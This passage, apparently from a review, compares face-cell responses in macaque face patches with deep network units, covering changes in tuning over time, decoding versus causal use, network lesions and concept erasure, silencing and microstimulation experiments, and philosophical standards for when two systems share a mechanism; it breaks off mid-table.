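A decoder trained on early responses can fail on later ones even if the axes have not changed. If every cell's response halved, for example, the decoder would make errors because it would place every face too close to the average. Here the direct measurements of the axes rule out such a simple explanation. Researchers often use the same procedure, called temporal generalisation, when they cannot measure the tuning of single cells. *All spectral frequencies of neural activity reveal semantic representation* recommends testing in both directions, as Shi and colleagues did, before concluding that the code has changed.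 In *Rotation-tolerant representations elucidate the time-course of high-level object processing*, decoding of objects peaked at about 120 and 200 milliseconds, and decoders from one peak did not work at the other. The code at the first peak partly returned after 350 milliseconds, so a change of code need not be permanent.

### Familiar faces have their own late axes

She and colleagues had found another change of axis two years earlier. They compared responses to 1,000 unfamiliar monkey faces and 36 familiar ones, which the monkeys knew from daily life or from seeing pictures and videos of them every day for at least a month. They recorded from AM and from face patches in two neighbouring regions, the temporal pole and the perirhinal cortex, which is important for visual memory.

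An axis computed from only 36 faces is a rough estimate, so She and colleagues computed one from the 36 familiar faces and, as a benchmark, another from 36 unfamiliar ones. They then compared each with the axis from the other 964 unfamiliar faces. In AM, both matched it equally well at first, but from 105 milliseconds the familiar axis matched it significantly less well. The same drop occurred later in the perirhinal patch and much more weakly in the temporal pole. It also occurred with 30 familiar and 30 unfamiliar faces selected to have closely matched features.

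The familiar faces that most excited a cell often lay in the middle of its ramp for unfamiliar faces. A general rise or fall in response would not explain this, because it would have left the order of the cell's preferences unchanged. Average response strength was also a poor sign of familiarity. Familiar faces produced weaker responses than unfamiliar ones when they made up about two thirds of the images, and stronger responses when they were rare. The axis changed in both cases.

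A decoder fitted to unfamiliar faces recovered the features of familiar faces well early in the response but poorly later. Decoding failed here when the faces changed from unfamiliar to familiar, whereas in Shi and colleagues' experiment it failed when the time changed. Testing a decoder only on held-out unfamiliar faces could therefore overestimate how well it would work on faces the monkey knows.

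Liang She and colleagues speculate that separate axes for familiar faces help the brain complete a remembered face from partial information without distorting how it represents unfamiliar faces. They did not test this.

### Where the switch comes from

Shi and colleagues tested several ways a cell might change its apparent tuning on its own, and found evidence against each. A strong response was not enough to trigger the change, because the 100 most effective objects produced an average response 1.29 times as strong as the 100 least effective faces, but only the faces triggered it. Nor did the change occur just because responses to weakly preferred faces caught up as responses to preferred ones faded, since the axis also reversed among the preferred half of the faces. Finally, raising the firing threshold of model cells, to mimic a cell that becomes harder to excite after its initial burst,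 left their axes nearly the same.

These results point to interactions between cells, either within the same patch or with a later one. Shi and colleagues favour the same patch, because ML reverses before AM, so AM's reversal cannot be the cause of ML's. But AM's initial response could still have helped to trigger the reversal in ML. In She and colleagues' recordings, AM's response to faces rose above baseline at about 85 to 95 milliseconds, before the reversal in ML was complete.

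Issa, Cadieu and DiCarlo (2018), in *Neural dynamics at successive stages of the ventral visual stream*, found evidence for feedback of this kind. They rearranged the parts of a monkey's face, for example by putting an eye in the centre, and chose 8 typical and 13 atypical arrangements that initially excited posterior face-selective sites about equally. Between 60 and 90 milliseconds, 66% of 115 posterior sites preferred the typical arrangements, but only 34% did between 100 and 130 milliseconds. In the anterior region, 78% of sites preferred typical arrangements in both windows.

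Images that initially produced strong responses in the central and anterior regions tended to produce weak ones later in the posterior region, with correlations of −0.52 and −0.36. The posterior region's early response barely predicted its later one. Issa and colleagues then fitted several simple network models. Models with lateral inhibition, in which units at the same stage suppress one another, did not reproduce the reversal. They fitted the data well with a model in which higher stages predict the activity of lower ones and the lower ones respond to the prediction errors.

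This is a serious alternative to the local explanation, but it concerns how the parts of a face are arranged rather than differences between whole faces, and the clearest reversal was in a region further back than ML. Issa and colleagues also accept that local connections could shape the posterior responses.

The best causal evidence concerns familiarity. Liang She and colleagues injected the perirhinal patch with muscimol, a drug that silences neurons, while they recorded from AM. The injection changed how strongly many AM cells responded, but the axes for familiar and unfamiliar faces still diverged. The perirhinal patch is therefore not necessary for that change, although other regions that send signals to AM might be. No comparable experiment has silenced AM while recording the faster switch in ML. Doris Tsao, who led both studies, told The Transmitter that early findings favour local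 circuits but that her team does not have "clinching evidence".

### What a network layer can match

A unit in a standard convolutional network gives one response to each image. If the unit is nonlinear, it may well have different axes for faces and for objects, but it cannot have different axes for the same face at 80 and 130 milliseconds, because its response has no time course. Adding units or training on more faces does not give it one. Kar et al. (2019) noted that the best models of inferotemporal cortex at the time were almost entirely feedforward and lacked the brain's recurrent connections, which link cells within an area or carry signals back to earlier areas.

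Adding recurrent connections is enough to produce a reversal. Shi and colleagues trained a small network of 100 units with the rule

$$h_t = \tanh(x_t + W h_{t-1})$$

where *h*ₜ holds the units' responses at step *t*, *x*ₜ is the input from outside and *W* contains the connections between the units. The input stayed the same for two steps, and training adjusted *W* until the second response was close to the reverse of the input. The network achieved this by a simple form of lateral inhibition.

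For small inputs, tanh(*x*) is close to *x*, so the first response is about *x* and the second is about *x* + *Wx*. For the second response to equal −*x*, the contribution of the connections, *Wx*, must be about −2*x*. The units that respond together must therefore inhibit one another about twice as strongly as the input excites them.

This shows that a simple circuit can reverse a population's tuning, but it is weak evidence that ML works this way, because the model was trained to produce the reversal. The model also leaves out the most distinctive parts of the result. It learned to reverse every input of the kind it received, whereas the cells reverse for faces but not for objects. Reversal alone also does not create tuning to new features.

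A feedforward network could compute the same two responses if a first layer produced *h*₁ and a second layer received both *h*₁ and the original input. The two codes would then be in different units in different layers, whereas in the monkey they are in the same cells at different times. Pairing each cell with one unit would therefore miss this correspondence, and pairing a whole patch with one layer could match at most one of the two codes.

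A single layer may still be a good model of one time window, though that would not make it a model of the whole response. An object-recognition network seems more likely to match the early responses, because the cells then use nearly the same axis for faces and objects, as the fc6 units do. A network trained to identify people might better match the late responses to faces.

Linear predictivity could easily miss the difference. Shi and colleagues predicted responses in both windows from the same AlexNet features, fitting new weights for each. An experimenter who does this may get decent scores in both windows even though the weights for many cells have changed sign. Fitting the weights in one window and testing them in the other would reveal the change.

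Averaging over the whole response can hide tuning that reverses over time. In the two-cell example, the first cell responds with *g* + 0.2*d* early and −*g* + *d* late. Its average over the two windows is 0.6*d*, which shows no tuning to the general feature, *g*, even though that feature strongly affected the cell in both windows. A network unit that responded only to eye distance, *d*, would match this average perfectly but would not match the cell in either window.

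## Whether the decodable information is used

The comparisons so far concern what the responses of cells and units contain. They leave open whether later stages of the brain or the network do anything with that content. Suppose a later stage bases a choice on its own weighted sum of the responses,

$$y = \sum_n u_n r_n$$

An experimenter's decoder has different weights, *c*ₙ. Silencing cell *n* changes the sum by −*u*ₙ*r*ₙ, which does not depend on *c*ₙ. A cell can therefore be useful for decoding but have no effect on the choice.

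For example, suppose cells A and B both respond to the distance between a face's eyes, but the animal's choice depends only on B. A decoder fitted to A recovers the eye distance. Its output also predicts the animal's choice, because the activity of A and B rises and falls together. Only an experiment that changes A's activity can show that the choice doesn't depend on A.

### The decoder's dictum

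In *Decoding the Brain*, Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017) object to what they call the "decoder's dictum", the common assumption that being able to decode information from a pattern of neural activity is strong evidence that the pattern represents it. Decoding shows that the information is there, but they call it a "representation" only if the system uses it.

Their best examples come from brain areas that researchers already understand. Most cells in the human motion area V5/MT+ respond to the direction of motion, compared with fewer than half in V1. Yet in one fMRI study, a classifier identified motion with 86% accuracy from V1 and only 65% from V5/MT+. Ranking the two areas by decoding accuracy would wrongly identify V1 as the motion specialist. V1 probably scored higher because its responses to different directions have a coarse bias that shows up in the scans and that V5/MT+ lacks.

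Defenders of the dictum reply that a linear classifier can stand in for the brain's own readout, since a neuron could compute the same kind of weighted sum. Many researchers distrust nonlinear classifiers because these can extract information that no neuron could extract in one step. Ritchie and colleagues answer that the brain may well compute weighted sums, but it need not use the weights the classifier found. They call linear classifiers "informationally greedy" because the classifiers use any difference between the conditions, including artefacts of the measurement.

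The motion example is a weaker objection to decoding from single-cell recordings. Neurons receive spikes as input, not fMRI signals, so a decoder fitted to spikes at least combines the kind of signal neurons receive, even if its weights differ from the brain's.

Relating decoding to behaviour gives somewhat better evidence that the brain uses the information. In a study that Ritchie and colleagues discuss, the category of a shape could be decoded from early visual areas and from the lateral occipital cortex, a region involved in recognising objects. Decoding succeeded when people answered correctly and failed when they answered wrongly only in the lateral occipital cortex. Ritchie and colleagues consider even this insufficient, because a region can carry information that merely correlates with the information the brain uses. They prefer to test whether a psychological model can predict behaviour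 from the arrangement of the neural responses. For example, people respond faster to images whose neural responses lie further from a classifier's boundary, as signal detection theory predicts. This test is more demanding, but cell A in the example above could also pass it.

### Removing units from networks

An experimenter can switch off any unit in an artificial network and observe the effect. Wang, Cao and colleagues (2022) did this with VGG-Face in *Face identity coding in the deep neural network and primate brain*, after measuring its units' responses to 500 photographs of 50 celebrities. They called a unit identity-selective if its response differed significantly between people. Some of these units responded unusually strongly to one person ("single-identity" units) and others to several people ("multiple-identity" units). The responses of the identity-selective units distinguished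 between people, including 50 who had not been used to select the units, while the responses of the remaining units did not.

The researchers then set groups of units to zero throughout the network:

| Units removed | Effect on telling people apart |
|---|---|
| Multiple-identity | little change |
| Single-identity | about the same as removing 10% of all units at random |
| Both groups | about the same as removing 30% at random |
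| 70–90% of all units, at random | ability lost |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the two groups can compensate for each other and that identity-selective units are critical. The second conclusion depends on how many units the groups contain. If the groups together make up 5% of the network, their units matter far more than the average unit, but if they make up about 30%, removing them does no more harm than removing the same number of units at random.

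The scores may also greatly overstate how accurately the damaged network itself named people. Wang and colleagues measured accuracy with a separate nonlinear classifier trained on each layer's responses, not with the network's own answers. Such a classifier can put more weight on the surviving units, which the network's own final layer cannot do. Later layers did receive the damaged input through their existing weights, so a loss of accuracy there still shows that they depended on the missing units.

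In *Single Unit Status in Deep Convolutional Neural Network Codes for Face Identification*, Parde, Hill and colleagues (2020) studied a network that describes each face with 512 units. They compared pictures of 3,531 people using random samples of these units. Their score is the probability that two pictures of the same person come out more similar than two pictures of different people, so guessing gives 0.5. The score was almost 1 with all 512 units, 0.95 with 16, 0.80 with four and 0.72 with two.

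These numbers fit a very simple model, although Parde and colleagues do not use it. If every unit contributes equally strong, independent evidence, with Gaussian noise, the score for *N* units is

$$\text{score} = \Phi(k\sqrt{N})$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and *k* is a constant. Choosing *k* to give 0.72 for two units predicts 0.80 for four and 0.95 for 16. It also predicts a score indistinguishable from 1 for both 512 units and 511. A unit can thus contribute as much as any other without its removal having any visible effect, so a small lesion that does no harm is very weak evidence that the network ignores the missing units. Parde and colleagues' own measurements support the idea of independent evidence, since 95% of the correlations between pairs of units were below 0.17 in size.

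The same 512 units also contain information that is of little use for the network's task. A linear decoder could estimate the angle of the head to within about 7 degrees and classify gender with 91% accuracy, though the network was not trained to do either. Information about the head's angle is more likely to hinder than help in matching two pictures of the same person. On average, identity explained 69% of the variance in a unit's response, while gender explained less than 0.5% and viewpoint about 0.2%.

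### Erasing a property

Since each unit carries information about several properties, removing units cannot isolate one of them. Another approach, called concept erasure, keeps all the units and removes one property from their joint activity. Let *r* be a layer's responses and *f* the property, both with their averages subtracted. The covariances between the units and the property form a vector *v* = *E*[*rf*]. The experimenter removes the part of each response that lies along *v*:

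$$r' = r - \frac{v\cdot r}{v\cdot v}\,v$$

The covariance between the new responses and the property is then *v* − *v* = 0. No weighted sum of the new responses correlates with the property, so even a refitted linear regression cannot recover it. The experimenter passes *r*′ to the rest of the network and checks whether the network's output changes.

Erasing gender can remove other information too. If the men's faces in a collection are wider than the women's on average and the sexes don't otherwise differ, the vector *v* points along face width, and erasing gender erases width as well. The network will then confuse two women who differ only in width. These errors could be mistaken for evidence that the network uses gender to recognise people, even if it doesn't.

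The erasure procedure can also remove too little. In the earlier two-unit example, no weighted sum could pick out the faces whose width and eye distance were both above average or both below. That property has zero covariance with each unit, so the procedure would remove nothing. Later layers contain nonlinear units, so they could still compute the property and use it. Unchanged answers after erasure therefore rule out only a linear use of the property at that layer.

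A third difficulty is that the altered responses may be unlike any that a real picture produces, and this alone could cause the network to make errors. A useful control is to erase a random direction along which the responses vary just as much. The most convincing result would be a specific impairment. For instance, erasing gender might ruin judgements of gender while leaving the network as good as before at telling two women apart.

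### Stimulating and silencing face patches

Experimenters alter the activity of a face patch with electric current, light or drugs. Each of these methods affects neighbouring cells with varied tuning, and none can subtract a chosen direction from the activity of the whole patch.

In *The effect of face patch microstimulation on perception of faces and objects*, Moeller, Crapse and colleagues (2017) found that applying small currents to macaque face patches strongly distorted the monkeys' perception of faces. The current had to reach the centre of a patch to have this effect. It did not change how the monkeys perceived many other objects, but it did change how they perceived apples and cartoon houses. Later stages evidently respond to what happens in the face patches, even for some objects that are only roughly face-like. The apple result also bears on Rossion and Taubert's question about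 round fruit, since it suggests that face patches contribute to seeing at least one kind.

Stimulation forces cells into a pattern of activity that pictures may never produce, so its effects don't easily show how the brain normally uses the patch's activity. The effects can also be hard to predict. *It is not just the category* (2022) reports that stimulating a body-selective patch affected monkeys' judgements of both bodies and inanimate objects, rather than simply making them choose "body" more often. The effect also depended on where the choice targets were on the screen.

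Silencing cells tests more directly whether normal activity is needed. Afraz, Boyden and DiCarlo (2015), in *Optogenetic and pharmacological suppression of spatial clusters of face neurons*, trained two macaques to report whether a computer-generated face was male or female. Each face appeared for a tenth of a second to the left or right of where the monkey was looking. The researchers had used a virus to give cells in and around what was probably ML a protein that silences them in response to light. On half of the trials they shone light on a region about a millimetre across, which typically removed a third of the spikes a picture evoked.

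At 17 sites with many face-selective cells, the light lowered accuracy by 2.0 percentage points for faces on the opposite side of the visual field, the side these cells mainly respond to. It had no significant effect for faces on the same side, or at 23 less face-selective sites nearby. Light delivered before the virus injection also had no effect, so tissue heating does not explain the deficit. Injecting muscimol, which silenced a region about three millimetres across, lowered accuracy more, by 5.5 points.

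Changed eye movements are also unlikely to explain the deficit, because a tenth of a second of viewing leaves almost no time to look around. *Inactivation of face-selective neurons alters eye movements when free viewing faces* (2024) found that silencing the middle face patch affects how monkeys look at pictures, but those monkeys could explore the pictures for ten seconds.

Afraz and colleagues also tested whether decodability predicts use. They divided the cortex they studied into 16 small regions and fitted a linear classifier of gender to the responses of the cells in each. The better the classifier did in a region, the more silencing that region harmed the monkeys' judgements, with a correlation of −0.6 between classifier performance and the change in accuracy. This is the most direct evidence discussed here that a linear decoder can approximate what the brain reads. Afraz and colleagues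 expect the correlation not to hold in an area such as V1, where silencing cells can harm a judgement even if that judgement can't be made from a weighted sum of their responses.

The evidence is limited. With 16 regions, the 95% confidence interval for that correlation runs from about −0.15 to −0.84. A region's face selectivity predicted the deficit almost as well, at −0.57, and the regions with the most information about gender also tended to be the most face-selective. Afraz and colleagues therefore could not rule out that the patch acts as a gate. If cells there must signal that a face is present before other areas can judge it, silencing them would impair judgements of gender even if no other area read gender from the patch. *A causal relationship between face-patch activity and face-detection behavior* (2017) links ML to finding faces in cluttered scenes, so a gate is plausible.

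### Same judgement, different features

Two systems can make the same judgement from different information in the picture. In *Implementation-Independent Representation for Deep Convolutional Neural Networks and Humans in Processing Faces*, Song, Qu and colleagues (2021) looked for such differences in judging whether a face is male or female, as in the monkey experiment. They retrained two networks for this task, reusing the features each had already learned. VGG-Face, which had learned to identify people, reached 98.6% accuracy, and AlexNet, which had learned to classify objects, reached 89.3%.

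To find out what drove the answers, Song and colleagues took a face midway between the average man and the average woman and added random patterns of light and dark. Some patterns tipped the answer towards "male" and others towards "female". Averaging the patterns for each answer and subtracting gives a "classification image":

$$\text{CI} = \overline{\text{noise}}_{\text{female}} - \overline{\text{noise}}_{\text{male}}$$

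Bright areas in a classification image show where extra light favoured the answer "female". Song and colleagues computed one from VGG-Face's answers to 20,000 noisy faces, another from the answers of 16 people who saw 1,000 each, and a third from AlexNet's answers. The correlation with people's classification image was 0.73 for VGG-Face and −0.04 for AlexNet. VGG-Face resembled people mainly in its use of coarse detail, with a correlation of 0.87 at the coarsest scale and 0.11 at the finest. A network with VGG-Face's architecture that had learned to classify objects also differed from people, so the difference between VGG-Face and AlexNet probably comes from their earlier training.

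One of Song and colleagues' own checks suggests more caution about their conclusion that AlexNet relied on completely different information. They used each classification image as a template for sorting 26,902 ordinary faces. The templates from people and from VGG-Face separated women from men by about 1.6 standard deviations, while AlexNet's separated them by only 0.35, and in the wrong direction. Since AlexNet classified most real faces correctly, its classification image must be a poor description of the features it uses for them. The correlation of −0.04 is good evidence that AlexNet and people react differently to noise on one ambiguous face, but it doesn't measure how far their features overlap on ordinary photographs.

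#### Comparing errors

Errors on ordinary pictures offer another way to compare two systems that are about equally accurate. Suppose each is right on 90% of the pictures. If their errors are unrelated, both will be right on 81% and both wrong on 1%, so they will agree in this sense on 82%. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{expected agreement}}{1 - \text{expected agreement}}$$

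Two sets of answers that are each 90% correct can agree on 82% of the pictures, which gives a kappa of 0, or on 94%, which gives a kappa of 0.67.

Networks and primates share some broad patterns of error. Wang and colleagues found that inverted faces were harder than upright ones to tell apart using VGG-Face's responses, and people also find inverted faces harder. *Topographic Deep ANN Models Predict the Perceptual Effects* (Schrimpf, McGrath and colleagues, 2024) reports that some networks' choices in object recognition resemble those of primates. But part of any such match comes from the pictures, because a dark or blurred face is hard for almost any system. In addition, most comparisons of face judgements use people, while most of the cell recordings come from monkeys, which may not recognise individual faces as people do.

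### Matching an intervention in both systems

A change in errors after an intervention is more informative than the errors themselves, because the difficulty of the pictures stays the same. In a matched test, researchers would pair a part of the network with a part of the cortex, intervene on both in the same way, and check whether the same judgements get worse.

Schrimpf and colleagues came close to this with a "topographic" network, whose units have positions on a simulated sheet of cortex. Training made neighbouring units respond more similarly, so face-selective units formed clusters. They simulated the effects of muscimol, light and electric current using measurements of how each affects nearby neurons, without fitting anything to the monkeys' behaviour. The network reproduced the main qualitative result of all five experiments they tried, including both of Afraz and colleagues' experiments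 on gender and Moeller and colleagues' stimulation experiment. With the units placed at random on the sheet, it reproduced only one of the five results.

The contrast with random placement shows that clustering matters, since a local intervention has a specific effect only if neighbouring cells have similar functions. It is weaker evidence that the network and the monkey use the information in the clusters in the same way, because many networks with clusters might correctly predict the direction of five effects.

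Mehrer, Lonnqvist and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Guided Microstimulation Steers Primate Visual Behavior*, made quantitative predictions and tested them in new experiments. They recorded responses to 4,000 images through grids of electrodes in the inferotemporal cortex of two macaques. They then slid a simulated grid over a topographic network's sheet until its responses matched the recorded ones best, which paired each electrode with a site in the network. The simulated current changed a unit's activity by an amount that fell off with its distance *d* from the electrode:

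$$\Delta r(d) = \min(r_{\text{base}} + \gamma f,\ r_{\max})\; e^{-d/\lambda}$$

Here *r*_base is the baseline firing rate, *f* is the number of pulses per second, *γ* converts pulses into extra firing, *r*_max is the maximum rate, and *λ* grows with the current.

The monkeys saw an image from a graded series and chose which end of the series it resembled more. Across sites and image series, the shifts in choices that the network predicted correlated at 0.53 with the shifts that real stimulation produced. This correlation is substantial given that the predictions were not fitted to the monkeys' choices, but it leaves about 72% of the variance unexplained, and the network tended to overestimate the effects. In a second experiment, stimulation significantly shifted one monkey's choices in the intended direction. Mehrer and colleagues could not repeat this experiment in the other monkey because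 the signals from its electrodes had deteriorated.

Neither study compares errors on individual faces, and existing silencing data are probably too sparse for that. In Afraz and colleagues' experiment, a session had about 1,600 trials, of which roughly 400 combined the light with a face on the affected side. Over 17 sessions, a drop of 2 percentage points amounts to some 140 extra errors, or about one for every three of the 400 faces. Grouping the faces would make the comparison feasible. For each group *k*, such as wide faces or faces with close-set eyes, the experimenter would compute

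$$\Delta_k = \text{error rate with intervention} - \text{error rate without}$$

in the monkey and in the network, and then correlate the two sets of values.

The experimenter could compare regions, as in these studies, or single cells and units, like the pairs that Higgins and colleagues found in AM. The experimenter would have to choose them using responses to other pictures and set the strength of the intervention by its effect on activity, not on behaviour; otherwise the match could result from the fitting. A useful control would be to intervene on a second site from which the same property can be decoded equally well. If later stages in both the monkey and the network rely more on the first site, intervening there should affect their errors more, even though decoding accuracy is the same at both sites.

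## How alike two systems must be to share a mechanism

A network layer could match AM in its decodable identity, its geometry and even some of its single-cell axes, but not in the time course of its responses. Whether the two share a mechanism then depends on how much detail must match. Requiring every detail to match would rule out all networks, because face cells work through ion channels and networks have none, while requiring only the same input and output would include any network that names people correctly. Neuroscientists and philosophers disagree about which standard between these extremes is useful.

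### When linearly readable information is enough

*Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models* (Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues, 2025) defines a representation as "linearly readable information". By this definition, if linear decoders recover the same face coordinates from a network layer and from a face patch, the two share that representation, even if their individual units and cells differ.

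The best argument for the definition is that a single neuron could compute a weighted sum, as noted earlier. If the same weighted sums can be computed from two populations, the next neuron could do the same job with input from either. The definition also applies to any pair of systems, so researchers can change one thing about a network and measure the effect.

Raugel and colleagues did this with DINOv3, a vision transformer that learns from unlabelled pictures. They trained eight versions, with between 21 million and 7 billion adjustable weights, and used linear regression to predict brain responses from each. The brain data were fMRI scans from eight people and much faster magnetic recordings from four. Three of the versions differed only in whether they were trained on 10 million everyday photographs, satellite images or microscope images of cells. Training improved the match with the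 brain in all three, and everyday photographs improved it most. Larger networks also matched the brain better. The order of processing matched too, since deeper layers best predicted later brain responses, with a correlation of 0.96 between a layer's depth and the time at which it predicted best.

This is good evidence about what makes a network's responses predict the brain's, but much weaker support for Raugel and colleagues' conclusion that the findings show "how machines can come to see like us". For the largest network, the correlation between predicted and actual fMRI responses averaged 0.09 across the brain and reached 0.45 at the best-predicted point, where the network explained about 20% of the variance. The researchers also accept that such coarse recordings may miss fine-grained neural mechanisms.

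### Whether a model needs the brain's parts

Kaplan and Craver (2011) require much more in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience*. They argue that a model explains something the brain does only if its variables correspond to the parts, activities and organisation of the mechanism responsible, and the mathematical relations between those variables correspond to causal relations between the parts. Without that mapping, the model only describes the data, however well it predicts them.

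The axis code shows why someone might want Kaplan and Craver's rule. It predicts an AM cell's response from 50 face-space coordinates, but nobody has found neurons that hold those coordinates and pass them to the cell. The axis code therefore does not predict how the cell would respond if someone silenced ML. Under the rule, it describes the cell but does not yet explain it, and the same is true of any network layer whose parts have no known counterparts in the brain.

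Other philosophers think the rule excludes good explanations. *Dynamical Models and Explanation in Neuroscience* (2015) presents one such explanation, a "minimal model", which explains a behaviour by leaving out details that make no difference to it. *Minimal models and canonical neural computations* (2014) raises similar difficulties for the rule from computational neuroscience.

Cao and Yamins (2021), in *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, keep the rule but allow the parts to be abstract. They first ask that a model be "runnable", meaning it can take new pictures of the kind the animal sees and produce the behaviour in question. If a network recognises objects using only firing rates, spikes and ion channels were not needed for that ability, at least at the level of detail under study. They compare this with a computer chip. Its voltages vary continuously, but at normal speeds ones and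 zeros describe it completely. If the chip runs too fast, that description fails and the voltages matter again.

Cao and Yamins require more of a mechanistic model than that it can be run. They discuss a seven-layer network that reproduces the output of a single cortical neuron very accurately, even for new inputs. They don't count it as a model of the neuron's mechanism, because its layers correspond to nothing inside the neuron. They do count convolutional networks as reasonable, though imperfect, models of the visual pathway. The top layers of these networks explain about 50% of the variance in the responses of inferotemporal neurons. Using an unpublished estimate, Cao and Yamins raise this to about 87% to allow for how imperfectly one animal's neurons predict another's. (Squaring the two correlations they quote, 0.7 and 0.8, and then dividing would give 77%.) They call the remaining failure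 "not just a mere trifle" and expect that better models will need recurrent connections. The reversal of tuning in face cells supports that expectation.

The disagreement is about what can count as a part. Cao and Yamins allow a weighted sum of many units to stand for one neuron, because researchers also use weighted sums to match one monkey's neurons with another's. Someone who reads Kaplan and Craver strictly could reply that a sum the experimenter fitted afterwards is not a component of the network, because nothing in the network computes it.

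Another criticism of prediction scores is that researchers infer likeness to the brain from correlations and rarely test it causally. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues, 2026) cites Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues for this criticism. Suppose a cell responds to eye distance and a network unit responds to face width, and the two measurements have a correlation of 0.8 in ordinary photographs. The unit then explains 64% of the variance in the cell's responses, even for photographs left out of the fitting. If an experimenter makes faces in which width and eye distance vary independently, the unit explains none of the variance. Chang and Tsao's synthetic faces give some protection against this mistake because their coordinates were uncorrelated, but most of the large comparisons use natural photographs and films, which give little.

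### Describing both systems at the same grain

In a version of this argument about minds, many philosophers held that very different brains could produce the same mental state, so studying the brain would reveal little about the mind. Bechtel and Mundale (1999), in *Multiple Realizability Revisited*, reply that much of the idea's appeal comes from using a broad criterion to classify mental states as the same and a fine one to classify brain states as different.

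In an earlier conference paper, Bechtel and Mundale (1997) used hunger as an example. Humans and octopuses have obviously different brains, but both look for food, so it seems natural to say that both feel hunger. They also differ in what they eat and how they look for it. Describing them in enough detail to distinguish their brains would therefore distinguish their hunger too. If the description is general enough for their hunger to count as the same, their brains might also count as the same.

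Comparisons of networks with face patches can go wrong in the same way. Describing the task as "recognising faces" and the hardware as spikes or silicon makes the two systems look like different solutions to one problem, when they may be solving different problems. Measurement can also create a mismatch. Comparing single network units with scans of the face patch AM makes the patch seem to carry less information than it does, while averaging a face cell's response over time can make a network unit seem more like the cell than it is.

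Using the same grain for both systems avoids these errors, but it doesn't determine which grain to use. Bechtel and Mundale think the choice depends on the purpose of the comparison. They point out that neuroscientists already use a fairly broad grain when they identify the same brain area in different individuals, and even different species, despite many differences in detail.

### Using one brain to judge another

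Cao and Yamins turn this practice into a standard. No two monkeys have the same neurons, so a name like "AM" already refers to what individuals have in common. Under their standard, a model's responses should be matched to a monkey's with the same kind of map needed to match one monkey's responses to another's, not a more flexible one.

Cao and Yamins suggest linear maps as a first guess for higher visual areas, partly because these are roughly the loosest maps that leave linear decoding unchanged. For the same reason, this standard would add nothing to the arrangement-blind tests in earlier sections. Cao and Yamins also think linear maps are too loose, partly because of face cells. A linear map can copy a few face-selective units into every output, turning a population that is 5% face-selective into one that is entirely face-selective, and real monkeys don't differ from each other that much.

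#### Finding the strictest map that works

*Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms*, by Imran Thobani and colleagues, including Cao and Yamins, proposes using data to find the right maps. The "inter-animal transform class" is the strictest set of maps that predicts one animal's responses from another's as accurately as possible. One set is stricter than another if it is a subset of the other. For example, the maps that only reorder neurons are a subset of the linear maps.

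The procedure begins with recordings from several animals that saw the same pictures. For each candidate set of maps, the researchers fit a map from one animal to another within the same brain area and test it on new pictures. They then check that the same kind of map does not make different areas look alike. Their score for this is

$$s = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

where *a* is the average dissimilarity between recordings of the same area in different animals, and *b* is the average dissimilarity between recordings of different areas. A score near 1 means that the maps join what belongs together and separate the rest. Finally, the researchers use the best candidate to predict the animal from the model and the model from the animal, as they would with two animals.

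Thobani and colleagues first tried this on artificial "animals", which were copies of one network trained from different random starting weights. Linear maps between the same layer of two copies were only moderately accurate because each unit's calculation ends with a nonlinear step. Before that step, the copies were related almost linearly.

These networks used the function softplus(*x*) = ln(1 + *e*ˣ), a smooth version of ReLU. Suppose a unit in one copy receives the inputs 2, 0 and −2 for three faces, and a unit in another copy receives −2, 0 and 2. The first unit responds with 2.13, 0.69 and 0.13, and the second with 0.13, 0.69 and 2.13. A straight line that correctly predicts the second unit's responses to the first and third faces from those of the first unit gives 1.56 for the middle face instead of 0.69. Undoing softplus, changing the sign and applying softplus again predicts all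 three responses correctly.

A map of this kind, which the researchers call a zippering transform, predicted one copy from another much better than linear regression did. A more flexible seven-layer network, trained on a million response patterns, did hardly any better. The zippering transform also separated different layers better than linear regression, soft matching or RSA. Linear regression can therefore be too loose, because it allows any mixing of units, and too strict, because it cannot undo a simple nonlinear change in their responses.

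The results from real brains were similar but less complete:

| Population | Data | Best at predicting the same area in another individual |
|---|---|---|
| Mice | 31 animals, six areas, 118 stimuli, recordings from neurons | an approximate zippering transform |
| People | seven visual areas, 1,000 photographs, fMRI | linear regression |

Soft matching predicted least well in both populations. The advantage of zippering disappeared in people, perhaps because fMRI is too coarse to show the nonlinear step. Regressions that favour a few large weights, like the one Prince and colleagues used on human face regions, also predicted one person's responses from another's less well than ordinary linear regression did.

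Thobani and colleagues conclude that good prediction and good separation don't conflict. Wu and colleagues found nearly the opposite, that looser maps separate brain regions less well, even though both groups used scans of people looking at 1,000 photographs. They may disagree because they scored separation differently. Suppose soft matching gives a similarity of 0.2 within areas and 0.1 between them, while linear regression gives 0.6 and 0.4. If dissimilarity is one minus similarity, *s* is 0.11 for soft matching and 0.33 for regression. Wu and colleagues instead divided the gap by the spread of the scores. If the spreads are 0.03 and 0.1, soft matching gets 3.3 and regression gets 2. The first score is higher for maps that make two brains look very similar, and the second is higher for maps that tell areas apart consistently. Someone who wants to know whether a network belongs with AM or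 with ML may care more about the second.

Mapping in both directions helped to choose between topographic and ordinary networks. The two kinds predicted human brain responses about equally well, but brain responses predicted the topographic networks clearly better. This agrees with earlier one-to-one matching, but neighbouring units in a topographic network respond alike, which could make them easier to predict for reasons unrelated to the brain. Thobani and colleagues have also tested only a few map types, and the copies in their simulation differed in fewer ways than animals do.

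### Networks that predict a brain as well as another brain does

Höfling and colleagues found that some networks already meet the standard set by brains on one common measure, linear predictivity. They compared 47 networks with 19 visual regions, including the fusiform face complex, using scans of ten people who watched more than 1,000 three-second films. In almost every region, the best networks predicted a person's responses at least as well as another person's scans did. In most regions, several networks of quite different design were effectively tied for first.

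Part of this success comes from noise. If two people share exactly the same signal in a region, but half the variance in each person's scans is noise, the correlation between their scans is only 0.5. A network has no measurement noise, so it can reach the same 0.5 while capturing just half the variance of the shared signal. Averaging nine people's scans to predict a tenth person's removes much of the noise, and Höfling and colleagues found that this sets a substantially higher standard.

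They also required the layer to match how well V1 predicts different brain regions. One person's V1 should predict another's V1 well, nearby areas less well and distant areas poorly, and a network layer that resembles V1 should show the same pattern. The numbers below are invented to show how the test works.

| Predictor | Score for V1 | Score for V4 | Score for a face region | Correlation with the brain's pattern |
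|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another person's V1 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 | |
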